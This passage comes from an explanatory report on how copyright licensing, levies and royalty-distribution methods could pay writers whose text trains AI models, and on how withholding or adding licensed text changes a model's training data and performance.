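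An extended licence under Article 12 also takes effect only in the country that adopts it. Doing all the copying in one member state and buying a licence there may not be enough, because models memorise some passages, and a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorisation can infringe copyright. A Spanish licence wouldn't protect a developer from such a claim in Germany. The developer might have to buy licences country by country, which would bring back much of the negotiation that collective licensing is meant to avoid. Developers would probably find it easiest to leave out countries whose languages have few speakers.

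Wolters Kluwer raises two further problems. If a licence covers only the copying involved in training, the developer is still liable when a model reproduces a memorised passage in an answer, but a licence that also covers answers takes much more control from authors. A developer with direct contracts might also have to pay twice. OpenAI already has permission to train on text from Spain's Prisa Media, so under a national licence it would pay again for the same articles unless the society gave it a discount.

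Axhamn still thinks an extended licence could be a fair and balanced way to get permission for training, because the parties negotiate the price and authors can refuse. Wolters Kluwer thinks it could be the best compromise among collective licences, but would rather build technical systems that let developers find and buy voluntary licences at scale.

### India's mandatory licence

India's proposal includes neither the negotiation nor the opt-out. An eight-member committee appointed by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published it as "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment" on the same day as the Danish approval. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes a plan to let developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties set under the law. The committee considered and rejected an extended collective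 licence, according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*.

The licence would cover everything a developer has lawfully accessed, and the developer would owe royalties only when it commercialises its system. Publishers could not withdraw text that is freely available online. A new non-profit body would collect the money for both members and non-members, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). Nasscom, India's technology industry association, sat on the committee and dissented. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom wanted a text-mining exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4.

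Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that collecting societies would pay only registered rightsholders, and that none of the money would support the public knowledge that models also learn from. An unregistered poet would lose the right to refuse as soon as the law took effect, but might get no money until she registered.

The plan would nearly remove coverage as a source of imbalance, at least for text that developers can lawfully access. In the running example, a developer could use all 30 billion words from large publishers and all 70 billion from small ones. If the quality filter passes 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, as before, 27 billion and 42 billion words remain, and the small publishers' share is 61%. If the developer then gives the large publishers twice the sampling weight, the small publishers' share falls to 44%. They have lost more than a third of their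 original 70% share, even though every word is licensed. Preventing that would require a rule about how developers use the text, such as a reserved share for some groups.

Permission to use a text also doesn't give a developer access to it. A weekly in a regional language may have its back issues on paper in a storeroom, and a mandatory licence wouldn't fund scanning them.

The proposal has stalled. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continues. On a first view of the facts, the judge found that OpenAI's training counts as fair dealing, an Indian defence to infringement. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts this with the committee's approach. The judge thought that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from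 many sources. That objection doesn't really apply to the committee's plan, under which developers would need only one licence. But if training is already lawful and free, developers have little reason to support a law that makes them pay for it.

The committee promised a second paper by February 2026. It still had not prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

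### The three-step test

A country that removes authors' right to refuse must also comply with international copyright law. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries permit copying without the author's consent only if the exception meets three conditions. It must apply to certain special cases, not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's rules and EU law set similar conditions.

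**Special cases.** A licence to train on nearly every published work seems too broad to be a special case. A World Trade Organization panel has interpreted the phrase to mean that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in scope. Defenders reply that exceptions for private copying also affect enormous numbers of works and survive. On their reading, an exception qualifies if the law defines the purpose and kind of use precisely enough, and "copying in order to train a model" could meet that standard. Wolters Kluwer leaves the answer open because it depends on the drafting.

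**Normal exploitation.** The legal scholar Martin Senftleben argues that the test should look at the market for each individual work. One article among billions of pages earns so little from training that a statutory licence hardly damages its market. This argument is convincing for a forum post or a short news item, but less so for a book, now that HarperCollins has sold training rights at $5,000 a title, or for a newspaper group that sells its whole archive. Publishers can argue that selling training licences has become a normal way to exploit such works, and that a statutory licence would replace their price with one set by the state. Developers can reply, as they do about lost fees in American fair use cases, that this assumes publishers have the very right in dispute. The conflict with normal exploitation is greater if the licence covers the model's answers, because those can compete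 directly with the original.

**The author's legitimate interests.** Fair payment can make up for much of the harm. Senftleben thinks even a broad exception could pass this step if authors get adequate payment and can still opt out. A statutory licence removes the opt-out. An author who objects to AI on principle, or who doesn't want a particular company to use her memoir, would be paid but couldn't refuse. Wolters Kluwer warns that such a scheme could be disproportionate however much it pays.

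According to Wolters Kluwer, if legislators write a licence narrow enough to pass the test, it will probably leave developers exposed to lawsuits over memorised text, but one broad enough to protect developers would probably fail. India's plan is vulnerable on the third step because it has no opt-out for openly available text. Its best defence may be that it pays authors, whereas the EU's Article 4 lets developers use work for free if its author has not opted out.

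Extended licences are easier to defend legally, though some commentators think that they also fail the test, or that requiring authors to opt out breaches the Berne Convention's ban on formalities. Axhamn regards them as closer to ordinary collective management than to compulsory licensing, because they depend on a negotiated contract and authors who never signed it can opt out. The opt-out is a weaker defence for AI than for radio if it has no effect on a model that has already been trained.

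### What the European Parliament asked for

The European Parliament rejected training without consent in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a resolution it adopted on March 10, 2026, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Members asked the European Commission to help each sector set up voluntary collective licences that individual creators and small firms could use, and insisted that developers respect a refusal. In a paragraph about payment for past uses, they opposed any framework giving developers a global training licence for a flat-rate payment.

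The resolution leaves more room for licences that cover people who never signed when news is used for retrieval or other purposes beyond training. It suggests that a society could be presumed to represent press publishers and journalists, who would remain free to license individually. Article 12 allows such a presumption. The presumption would help small newspapers that never join a society get paid when a chatbot uses their articles in answers, but it wouldn't add those articles to a training corpus.

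One of the resolution's recitals calls for AI systems to take account of the full range of press publications and not to favour some over others. None of the licensing measures would require this, since a developer could buy a licence for a whole sector and train only on its three largest newspapers.

The resolution isn't binding. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised to explore whether licensing needs new measures, and said it was preparing a review of the 2019 directive. It was also finishing a study of a central opt-out registry that would recognise works by their content. Such a registry could apply an opt-out to copies of a text on other websites, which a robots.txt file can't do.

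### Levies that come with permission

Some developers would rather pay a charge than negotiate. Later in March 2026, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that sells AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mensch calls the current opt-out system "unworkable in practice" and complains that American and Chinese rivals train under looser rules.

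In its policy playbook, Mistral AI proposes that money from the levy go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, the law would protect developers from liability for training on material accessible on the web. A publisher that had reserved its rights in text on an open website would presumably have no claim against a developer that trained on it, so the proposal would work like a statutory licence for the open web.

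A Mistral executive suggested a rate of 1% to 1.5% of revenue to AFP, while *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) gives 3% to 5%. On €10 billion of European revenue, the lowest of these rates would raise €100 million a year and the highest €500 million. AFP also mentions the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle a class action. A company paying 1.5% would need $100 billion of European revenue to owe that much in a year. The comparison is rough because the settlement was a one-off payment, but it shows why a developer might find the levy attractive. Mistral has a particular interest in protection from copyright claims, since the news site Mediapart accused it in February of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs and that popular works are hard to exclude because so many copies circulate online.

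Torregano reports a cautious welcome from Sacem, the French music society, while producers prefer voluntary licences. A fund for new content also wouldn't necessarily pay the people whose writing Mistral trained on. It could change future corpora a little by paying for more writing. At an assumed price of ten cents a word, €100 million would buy a billion words, or a ten-thousandth of a ten-trillion-word corpus. A billion words would be a large addition for a language with only a few billion published words, but only if the money were spent on writing in that language.

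Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* points out a weakness in the voluntary alternative. GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a language model from licensed text, has in effect created a levy by contract. But only a law can compel the large commercial developers to take part, and they earn most of the revenue that such a system would share.

#### Open Future's fund

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on November 10, 2026, works out a similar exchange in more detail. The think tank consulted Mistral, among others, but describes the proposal as its own. A company would owe a percentage of its EU revenue if it sold access to a model trained on publicly available content. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, at least until someone sold access to such a model. In return, publishers could no longer use Article 4 to keep openly available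 text out of training.

The larger part of the fund would go to rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would support libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future has not decided how large the shares would be. Senftleben objects to statutory payments partly because charging developers up front can stop a model from being built. The plan avoids that objection because companies would pay out of sales.

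Publishers would still control paywalled text, so developers would have to license it. The scheme would also exclude retrieval. These limits should help the scheme pass the second step of the three-step test, because they leave the most valuable archives on the open market.

They also make the effect on the corpus hard to predict. In the opt-out example, ending reservations would make all 100 billion words usable, and the small publishers' share would return to 70%. But large publishers could then put the 18 billion words they had reserved behind paywalls. Developers would be left with 12 billion words from large publishers and 70 billion from small ones, so the small publishers' share would be 85%, about the same as when publishers could opt out.

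Under Open Future's plan, publishers and writers could keep their work out of training only by hiding it from the public as well. Large newspapers with many subscribers can afford to do that, but a free local paper that lives on advertising would lose its readers if it put up a paywall, and a poet who posts her work online usually wants people to find it.

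## How the money is divided and which writing it rewards

Open Future's plan would guarantee authors a share of its fund, but somebody would still have to decide how much each author gets. Music collecting societies have made such decisions for over a century. Their methods work fairly well for text when a chatbot looks up an article, but badly when a model trains on one.

### From one fee to many payments

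A radio station with a blanket licence pays the same fee whatever it plays, so the society has to find out separately which songs it used. The station may supply a complete log, or the society may survey a sample of broadcasts. The society then gives each use a number of credits. A song on a large network usually earns more credits than the same song on a small station, and a featured song earns more than background music. If the society collects fees F and makes deductions D, a member's payment is

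$$\text{payment}_i = (F - D) \times \frac{\text{credits}_i}{\sum_j \text{credits}_j}$$

Any rule that gives one member more credits therefore leaves less for everyone else.

ASCAP took in $1.945 billion in 2025 and paid out $1.759 billion, or about 90%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish society SGAE distributed $406M to over 97,000 members in 2025*. Its British and German counterparts, PRS for Music and GEMA, each paid out about 86%. ASCAP's payments average roughly $1,600 for each of its 1.1 million members, but a typical member probably gets much less, because a few hits account for so many performances.

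Screenrights, an Australian society that collects payment when television programmes are copied for education, first subtracts its running costs from what it collects. It then sets aside 0.25% for late claims and 1.9% for the owners of artistic works. If it collected A$10 million and had costs of A$1.5 million (both invented figures), it would have about A$8.3 million left to divide. It pays by the minute copied, at a lower rate for news and current affairs than for programmes that teachers are likely to keep. A society that collects for text could similarly pay less for a newspaper article than for a textbook chapter.

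### How ASCAP moved from standing to performances

In its early decades, ASCAP split its income equally between writers and publishers, then ranked the writers in classes. Committees chose each writer's class by seniority and by the prestige and popularity of the writer's catalogue. A veteran could therefore earn more than a newcomer whose song was on the radio every night. The 1941 consent decree left this system largely in place but required ASCAP to apply it fairly. The 1950 revision required ASCAP to give primary weight to performances, as measured by objective surveys. After another court order in 1960, writers could choose to be paid based on current performances alone.

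Suppose two writers share $1,000. One has been a member of the society for 20 years and had 100 performances this year, while the other joined a year ago and had 300. If the society counts only performances, the newcomer gets $750. If it divides half the money by performances and half by years of membership, the newcomer gets about $399.

Counting seniority in payments gave older songwriters a steadier income. It also prolonged the effect of ASCAP's strict admission rules, because a country songwriter who could not join until the 1940s had no earlier years of membership to count.

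### What a survey misses

Payment by performance is only as accurate as the count. Suppose a society surveys 1% of broadcasts, chosen at random, and pays $1 per performance. Each performance in the survey stands for 100, so it earns $100. If stations play a song 20 times, the chance that the survey misses every one is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The table covers 1,000 writers who each have one such song. It also shows what happens if the society makes no payments below $150.

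| Plays in the survey | Number of writers | Payment with no minimum | Payment with a $150 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 818 | $0 | $0 |
| One | 165 | $100 | $0 |
| Two or more | 17 | $200 or more | $200 or more |
| *Average* | | *$20* | *About $3.50* |

With no minimum, writers with 20 plays receive the correct amount on average under the survey, though 82% of them get nothing. A writer with 2,000 plays faces much less risk, since her payment will usually be within about $450 of the correct $2,000. The minimum hardly ever affects her, but it takes away more than four-fifths of what the rarely played writers would have earned as a group.

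A society can avoid most of this loss by carrying small balances forward until they reach the minimum. The writer may wait years for the money but loses it only if the balance expires.

More accurate counting doesn't always help writers. If the society counted every broadcast, each of the 1,000 writers would be owed $20, and a $50 minimum payment would leave them all with nothing. Under the 1% survey, the same minimum would have no effect, because the smallest possible payment is $100.

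The calculation assumes that the survey picks broadcasts independently of one another. If it instead picks 1% of stations and records everything they play, a song with all 20 plays on one local station has a 99% chance of earning nothing. A song with one play on each of 20 stations still has an 82% chance. Regional writers' earnings therefore depend heavily on how a society draws its sample.

### Money without a known owner

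Streaming services log every play, so no survey is needed, but a log may list the recording without the songwriter. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC) has administered a statutory blanket licence for streaming and downloads in the United States since January 2021. It has to match each recording in the logs to a song in its database and then find the song's owners.

The services also handed over $397 million in royalties from earlier years that they had failed to match. In five years, The MLC matched and paid out over $229 million of this, or nearly 58%, according to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). Newer royalties have been matched at a higher rate, and the match rate for all periods together is now over 92%, according to The MLC's *April 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026). But $614.9 million in blanket royalties still awaited payment in February 2026, according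 to The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* (2026). About $328.2 million of this had no matching song, and the rest was unclaimed or on hold.

The law requires The MLC to distribute royalties it can't match to an owner or can't pay. It intends to start in early 2027 with the royalties left over from January 2021, then distribute one further month's worth at a time, according to The MLC's *Quarter Note Q1 2026* (2026). Each service's leftover money will go to the owners already paid from that service's royalties, in proportion to what they received. If a service owes $100 million and The MLC matches $92 million of it, a publisher that received 30% of the matched money ($27.6 million) will also get 30% of the remaining $8 million ($2.4 million).

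A disproportionate share of the leftover money probably comes from songs by self-releasing writers with no publisher to register them, so dividing it this way moves income from small owners to large ones. Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, gives songwriters much the same warning and urges them to register, but says The MLC will distribute $424 million in April. The MLC announced that figure in 2021, when the services transferred their old royalties. It has since paid out most of that money and will begin processing the rest only after payments from the newer pool are under way, according to a leaflet from The MLC (2026).

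The CLA has a similar rule for foreign writers. If it can't distribute money it has held for more than three years for rightsholders outside the UK, it may pass that money to its own members or to a fund for good causes and collective licensing overseas. Money collected for a Kenyan novelist whose work British schools copy could therefore go to British novelists.

Finding owners could be even harder for AI training data. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. If an aggregator copies a village paper's article and drops the byline, the society may pay the aggregator. Extended and statutory licences make the problem worse, because they collect money for people who have never registered with anyone. If the society can't find the owners of 30% of a $1 million fund and shares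 that $300,000 among the other owners, their income rises by 43%.

### Four ways to divide a training fee

A developer can't log which texts a trained model draws on the way a radio station logs the songs it plays, so a society that licenses training needs some other basis for dividing the money.

Suppose a society has $90,000 to divide between two national newspapers, the Courier and the Herald, and a village weekly. The Courier supplies 60,000 articles and the Herald supplies 100,000 shorter ones. Each paper's articles total 45 million words. The weekly supplies 20,000 articles totalling 10 million words. When a chatbot looks up articles to answer questions, 70% of the text it draws on comes from the Courier, 25% from the Herald and 5% from the weekly.

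| Rule | Courier | Herald | Village weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per article | $30,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay per word | $40,500 | $40,500 | $9,000 |
| Pay by measured contribution | $35,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Pay by share of answers | $63,000 | $22,500 | $4,500 |

**Equal pay per work** is cheap to run and favours people who write many short pieces. A poet with 200 poems would earn 200 times as much as a novelist with one book. It's also easy to exploit, since the Courier could match the Herald's payment just by splitting its articles into shorter ones.

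**Pay per word** removes that incentive but rewards length. At this example's rate of $0.0009 a word, a million words earn $900, and a language model can write them for a few dollars. A society that paid for them would soon pay human writers very little. It would need to test who wrote the text or limit how much each member could submit.

#### Measuring each source's contribution

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the value of joint work according to what each participant adds. To apply it here, the society needs a way to score a model, so suppose it writes 90 questions. A model trained on the Courier alone answers 60 of them, and so does one trained on the Herald alone. The two papers overlap on 50 questions, so a model trained on both answers 70. A model trained on the weekly answers 20 questions about its village that neither national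 paper covers.

How much a source adds depends on which sources came before it. If the Courier comes first it adds 60 correct answers, but if it comes after the Herald it adds only 10. The Shapley value averages over every possible order:

| Order | Courier adds | Herald adds | Weekly adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, Herald, weekly | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Courier, weekly, Herald | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Herald, Courier, weekly | 10 | 60 | 20 |
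| Herald, weekly, Courier | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Weekly, Courier, Herald | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Weekly, Herald, Courier | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| *Average* | *35* | *35* | *20* |

The averages add up to 90, so each correct answer is worth $1,000. In general, for *n* sources,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{earlier sources and } i) - v(\text{earlier sources}) \right]$$

where *v* is the score of a model trained on those sources.

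Removing one source at a time and paying for the drop in the score would be simpler, but it would pay nothing for coverage that sources share. Removing either national paper lowers the score by only 10, because the other still covers the 50 questions they share. The national papers would get $10,000 each and the weekly $20,000, leaving $50,000 unpaid even though the reporting on the shared questions had clearly been useful.

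The weekly does better under the Shapley value than under the other three rules because no other source has its information. But this depends entirely on the questions. Twenty of the 90 were about one village, which is a generous share. If the society sampled real users' questions instead, none might be about the village, and then the weekly would earn nothing. The Shapley value divides the credit for answering the questions, but whoever chooses them still has to decide what a model should know.

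The method also rewards duplicates. Suppose the Courier's owner registers a second title with the same articles. The owner now has two of the three titles that share the credit for the 50 common questions, so its income rises from $35,000 to about $43,300, while the Herald's falls to about $26,700. A society would have to detect copies before calculating payments.

The biggest obstacle is the computation needed to train a model on every combination of sources. Three sources have seven possible combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Researchers therefore use estimates. Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on samples of the data and extrapolating to the full-sized model, though they list the reliability of such estimates across different tasks as an open problem. Most methods instead start with a finished model's output and try to trace it back to training examples, according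 to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), which counts Shapley-based attribution among them. A society could also estimate contributions for whole groups of publishers, which would take less computation, but it would then need one of the simpler rules to divide each group's money.

### Paying by appearance in answers

The AI companies that already share revenue mostly avoid the problem by paying for retrieval. ProRata sells a search tool that publishers put on their own websites, and the tool shows advertising with its answers. According to the Reuters Institute, ProRata estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and divides half the revenue in those proportions. If an answer brings in two cents, the publishers share one cent, and a weekly that supplied 5% of the answer gets a twentieth of a cent. To earn $1,000, the weekly would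 need to supply 5% of two million such answers. Publishers can also earn money for hosting or selling the advertisements, which helps sites that already have many readers.

Under Yahoo's agreement with the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), each publisher's payment depends on how the AI product uses its work and whether the answer credits it. In Guaglione's example, a publisher whose article the system uses to check a fact might get less than one whose detailed election results appear in the answer with a credit. Guaglione quotes the ILC's Doug Leeds as saying that the percentage of revenue it charges rises as a licensee grows, so that new companies can afford to enter the market. The ILC keeps part of the money for its costs, as ASCAP does.

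If a credited display counted four times as much as a fact check (an invented weight), and the system used two publishers' work equally often, one only for credited displays and the other only for fact checks, the first would get 80% of the money and the second 20%. The second publisher's work may have stopped the chatbot from giving a wrong answer, but users would not see that it had been used.

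Leeds had earlier told Digiday that the collective's model would probably include thresholds like those at Spotify and Apple. Spotify pays no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. A similar minimum for each article would hurt publishers whose work appears in many answers overall but whose individual articles each appear in only a few, unless the ILC counted a publisher's articles together.

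Other companies use similar measures. Perplexity gives participating publishers 80% of the fees from a subscription and divides the money by engagement, according to PPC Land's *IAB Europe unveils framework for AI publisher compensation*. Under an agreement with the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, the AI company Bria pays according to how often a publisher's work contributes to an answer, Digiday reports. Google has also been expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme, which has met some scepticism, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026) in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*.

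All these schemes favour writing that answers common questions, which suits news agencies, recipe sites and reference works. A model may have learned a good deal about dialogue from a novel, but a chatbot is unlikely to retrieve that novel to answer a question. Paying for writing each time it appears in an answer is therefore a poor way to divide a training fee, even though appearances are the easiest thing to measure. The money can also miss the publisher that did the reporting. If a village weekly uncovers a scandal and another paper rewrites the story, the second paper gets the payment when a chatbot retrieves its version.

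### Who could claim from the Anthropic settlement

Eligibility has to be decided before any formula applies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case over its library of pirated books. Datamation's *Publishers Launch Payment System to Make AI Companies Pay for Content* describes the amount as a record. Under the terms filed in September 2025, the settlement covers about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, before legal fees. It pays equally per work, so a short poetry collection receives the same amount as a bestseller.

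The settlement counts a book only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was in one of the two pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror.
- It has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number.
- Its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.

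The registration rules follow from American law. Owners who registered in time can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 for a deliberately infringed work without proving a loss. An owner who registered late would have to prove actual harm, which for one pirated copy might be little more than the price of the book.

The eligible books equal about 7% of the more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded. The proportion of titles left out is smaller than this suggests, because many of the copies were duplicates. But the rules clearly favour authors whose publishers routinely register books in the United States, as large American trade houses usually do. A Danish novelist had no need to register at home and may never have thought to do so in the United States. Self-published writers and scholars at small presses could also miss out because nobody had registered their books.

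For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the money equally by default. The money settles claims over past copying and doesn't license future training, so it doesn't directly affect whose writing later models learn from.

### Whether payment changes what people write

Payment could still affect later corpora if it leads people to write more or differently. Jia and colleagues argue that the supply of varied, high-quality text will shrink if the people who produce it get nothing. This is plausible for professional reporting, but they don't measure it. Reddit's volunteers wrote an enormous archive without payment, and New York's Yiddish composers were writing songs before radio stations paid them.

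Music provides some evidence that payment affects what people create. BMI's advances helped to finance new music, though they were not the only cause of its rise. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs, using automated accounts to stream them, and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. If the charges are true, payment per play led to a great many new songs, but not the kind that royalties are meant to encourage.

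For most writers, the sums may be too small to make much difference. The twentieth of a cent in the ProRata example is too little to encourage anyone to cover a council meeting. But the $20,000 a year that Poynter expected small outlets to receive would cover half of a reporter's $40,000 salary, which could matter a great deal to a village weekly if it hires the reporter.

Rijo (2026) points out in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that licensing fees go to rightsholders and not necessarily to authors. A publisher might spend its fee on new books, debt or dividends. If the publisher keeps the whole fee, the author has no new financial reason to write, although the publisher may have more reason to commission her.

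Payment by appearance could change what publishers commission even if it doesn't increase the total. A publisher that earns more for a displayed answer than for a fact check has a reason to publish short, quotable answers to common questions, much as web editors already write headlines to suit search engines. It would have less reason to pay for a long investigation that other outlets will summarise. So far this is only an argument from incentives, since the ILC has just signed its first licensee.

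Once payments have run for a few years, researchers could test whether they change how much publishers publish, or on what subjects. Comparing members with non-members would be unreliable, because publishers that join may already be growing faster. If the ILC sets a minimum payment, a better test would compare publishers that fall just short of it with those that just reach it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the money, so a later difference in what they publish would be good evidence that the payment caused it.

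## What models know when text is withheld or added

Paying for a text's contribution to a model makes sense only if the model would be different without that text. Researchers can test this by training models that differ only in their training data. Leaving websites that refuse AI crawlers out of English training data has made little measurable difference. Models changed more when researchers added copyrighted books and newspapers to Norwegian training data, but mainly in how well they handled the language.

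### Levendowski's argument about free text

The worry that copyright would skew training data is older than ChatGPT. *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (Levendowski, 2018) argued that the law steers developers towards text that is easy to get and carries little risk of a lawsuit. Levendowski called such text "biased, low-friction data".

Her main example is a set of 1.6 million emails from Enron, a Texan energy company that collapsed during a fraud investigation. A federal regulator put the emails online in 2003. The people who wrote them may still hold copyright, but former Enron employees are very unlikely to sue, so researchers have used the emails for years to train spam filters and other systems. The staff of one company are not a representative sample of people who write emails.

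Books out of copyright carry no legal risk, but they are old. When Levendowski wrote, most American works in the public domain dated from before 1923. A model trained only on those would have no examples of the abbreviation LGBTQ or of people proudly calling themselves "queer". Wikipedia is modern and free to reuse, but a 2011 survey found that 8.5% of its editors were women (another estimate was about 16%). Levendowski noted that its article on the American football player Rob Gronkowski ran to nearly 4,000 words, while Stanleyetta Titus, a suffragist and one of the first women admitted to the New York bar, had no article.

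Unlike newcomers, large companies could escape this problem by buying data or collecting it from their own users. Levendowski proposed fair use as the remedy, because if anyone may train on copyrighted works, anyone can fill the gaps. *Fair Learning*, another law article, similarly argues that broad access to training data would make AI systems "better, safer, and fairer".

Levendowski's opening example is awkward for her proposal to reduce bias by training on more copyrighted works. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a tool that represents words by how people use them together. Researchers found that it completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The tool had learned this from Google News articles, which are copyrighted, and Google had licensing deals with news agencies. Levendowski concedes that copyrighted works aren't neutral, but she expects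 adding more of them to dilute the bias, and thinks developers could choose works to offset particular gaps. Dilution works only if the added text is less biased in the relevant way, which someone would have to check.

Most large developers have since trained on copyrighted web pages without waiting for permission, so her prediction describes them poorly. It better describes the few projects that use only text nobody can object to.

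### What is in a corpus of free text

The Common Pile is the best documented of these projects. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted works out of copyright and works whose owners allow anyone to use, change and share them for any purpose.

| Type of source | Examples | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | Open-access papers, medical articles | Academics |
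| Government and law | US regulations, patents back to 1782, British parliamentary debates, court opinions | Officials, politicians, judges, inventors |
| Books | Mostly American library copies from before 1929 | Authors of about a century ago or earlier |
| Teaching materials | Open textbooks and lesson plans | Teachers and academics |
| Discussion | Stack Exchange, GitHub, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system | Programmers and other enthusiasts |
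| Wikis | Wikipedia and similar sites, in English | Volunteers |
| Software | Openly licensed code | Programmers |
| Video | Transcripts of over 1.1 million YouTube videos | People on some 2,000 chosen channels |
| Web pages | Creative Commons sites, including a few news sites | Owners who chose an open licence |

A model trained on this mixture would encounter the word LGBTQ, because the papers, wikis and videos are recent. Books still have the age problem that Levendowski described. American copyright in these older works lasts 95 years, so the public domain cutoff moves forward one year each January, and a novel published in 1970 will enter the public domain in 2066. Living novelists and most journalists are therefore nearly absent, while people whose employers or communities publish openly, such as scholars, civil servants and programmers, are over-represented.

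Small websites are also more likely to be left out, even if their owners want to share. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons notice. The notice may cover only one photograph on the page, so they manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept those that licensed everything. A blogger with an open licence and a few hundred posts was unlikely to be among the 1,000. Checking a licence, like negotiating one, takes about as much work for a small site as for a large one, but a small site offers too little text to justify it.

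Common Corpus, another dataset, is about as large, at 7.4 terabytes, but covers more languages and so has much less English. KL3M, at 3 terabytes, consists almost entirely of government documents. Its makers rejected a common Creative Commons licence that requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, which excluded Wikipedia because it uses that licence.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models on the Common Pile, each with 7 billion parameters (weights). The models performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing. Text that is free to use can therefore produce a competent model by the standards of 2023. But a model could match Llama on general tests and still know little about recent novels or local news, if the tests rarely cover them.

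### Removing the sites that refuse crawlers

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of refusals by removing only the sites that had opted out. The Common Pile can't be used for this because it differs from an ordinary web corpus in almost every respect.

Opting out was still fairly new when Shayne Longpre and colleagues surveyed websites' restrictions on crawlers in 2024. Among the sites that mattered most in their data, some blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021, and blocks on OpenAI's crawler began in mid-2023. By April 2024, honouring these restrictions would have removed 5–7% of the tokens in three widely used web corpora.

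Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that a filter had selected for educational value. They deleted every page from sites whose robots.txt file blocked any of the main AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that Common Crawl had copied years before the block. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the reduced collection.

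Removing the refusing sites lowered the collection's share of news articles and of science and technology text, and raised its share of personal blogs. The mix of subjects and formats otherwise hardly changed. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8%.

The second model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, in which a model must work out what a pronoun or a missing word refers to. It scored 5.3 points higher there, and nothing about the deleted sites explains why. Without Winogrande, the averages are 41.4% for the full collection and 41.1% for the reduced one. With or without Winogrande, the difference between the averages is small enough to be an accident of training.

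The experiment held the amount of training constant. The reduced collection still had about 4.5 trillion tokens, 45 times as many as each model used, so neither model ran short of text. Fan and colleagues therefore measured the effect of changing the mix of text. A developer that had already used all its text would also have less to train on if some were withheld.

#### Tables, false claims and medicine

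On a set of factual questions called Pinocchio, however, the model trained without the refusing sites did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and was easier to fool with altered facts. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because scientific and medical sites contain many tables and newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, but they didn't test either explanation directly.

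They also continued training the model that had not seen the refused text, either on more of the same data or with one group of refusing sites put back late in training. Adding news sites, or mathematics and science sites, made no consistent difference. Adding medical sites such as WebMD and the JAMA journals did, at least after longer training.

| Text in the final stage | Biomedical research questions, after 100 billion tokens | The same, after 1.7 trillion | Public health and science claims, after 100 billion | The same, after 1.7 trillion |
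|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusing sites | 57.4% | 61.4% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Medical sites put back | 57.0% | 63.0% | 42.1% | 46.9% |

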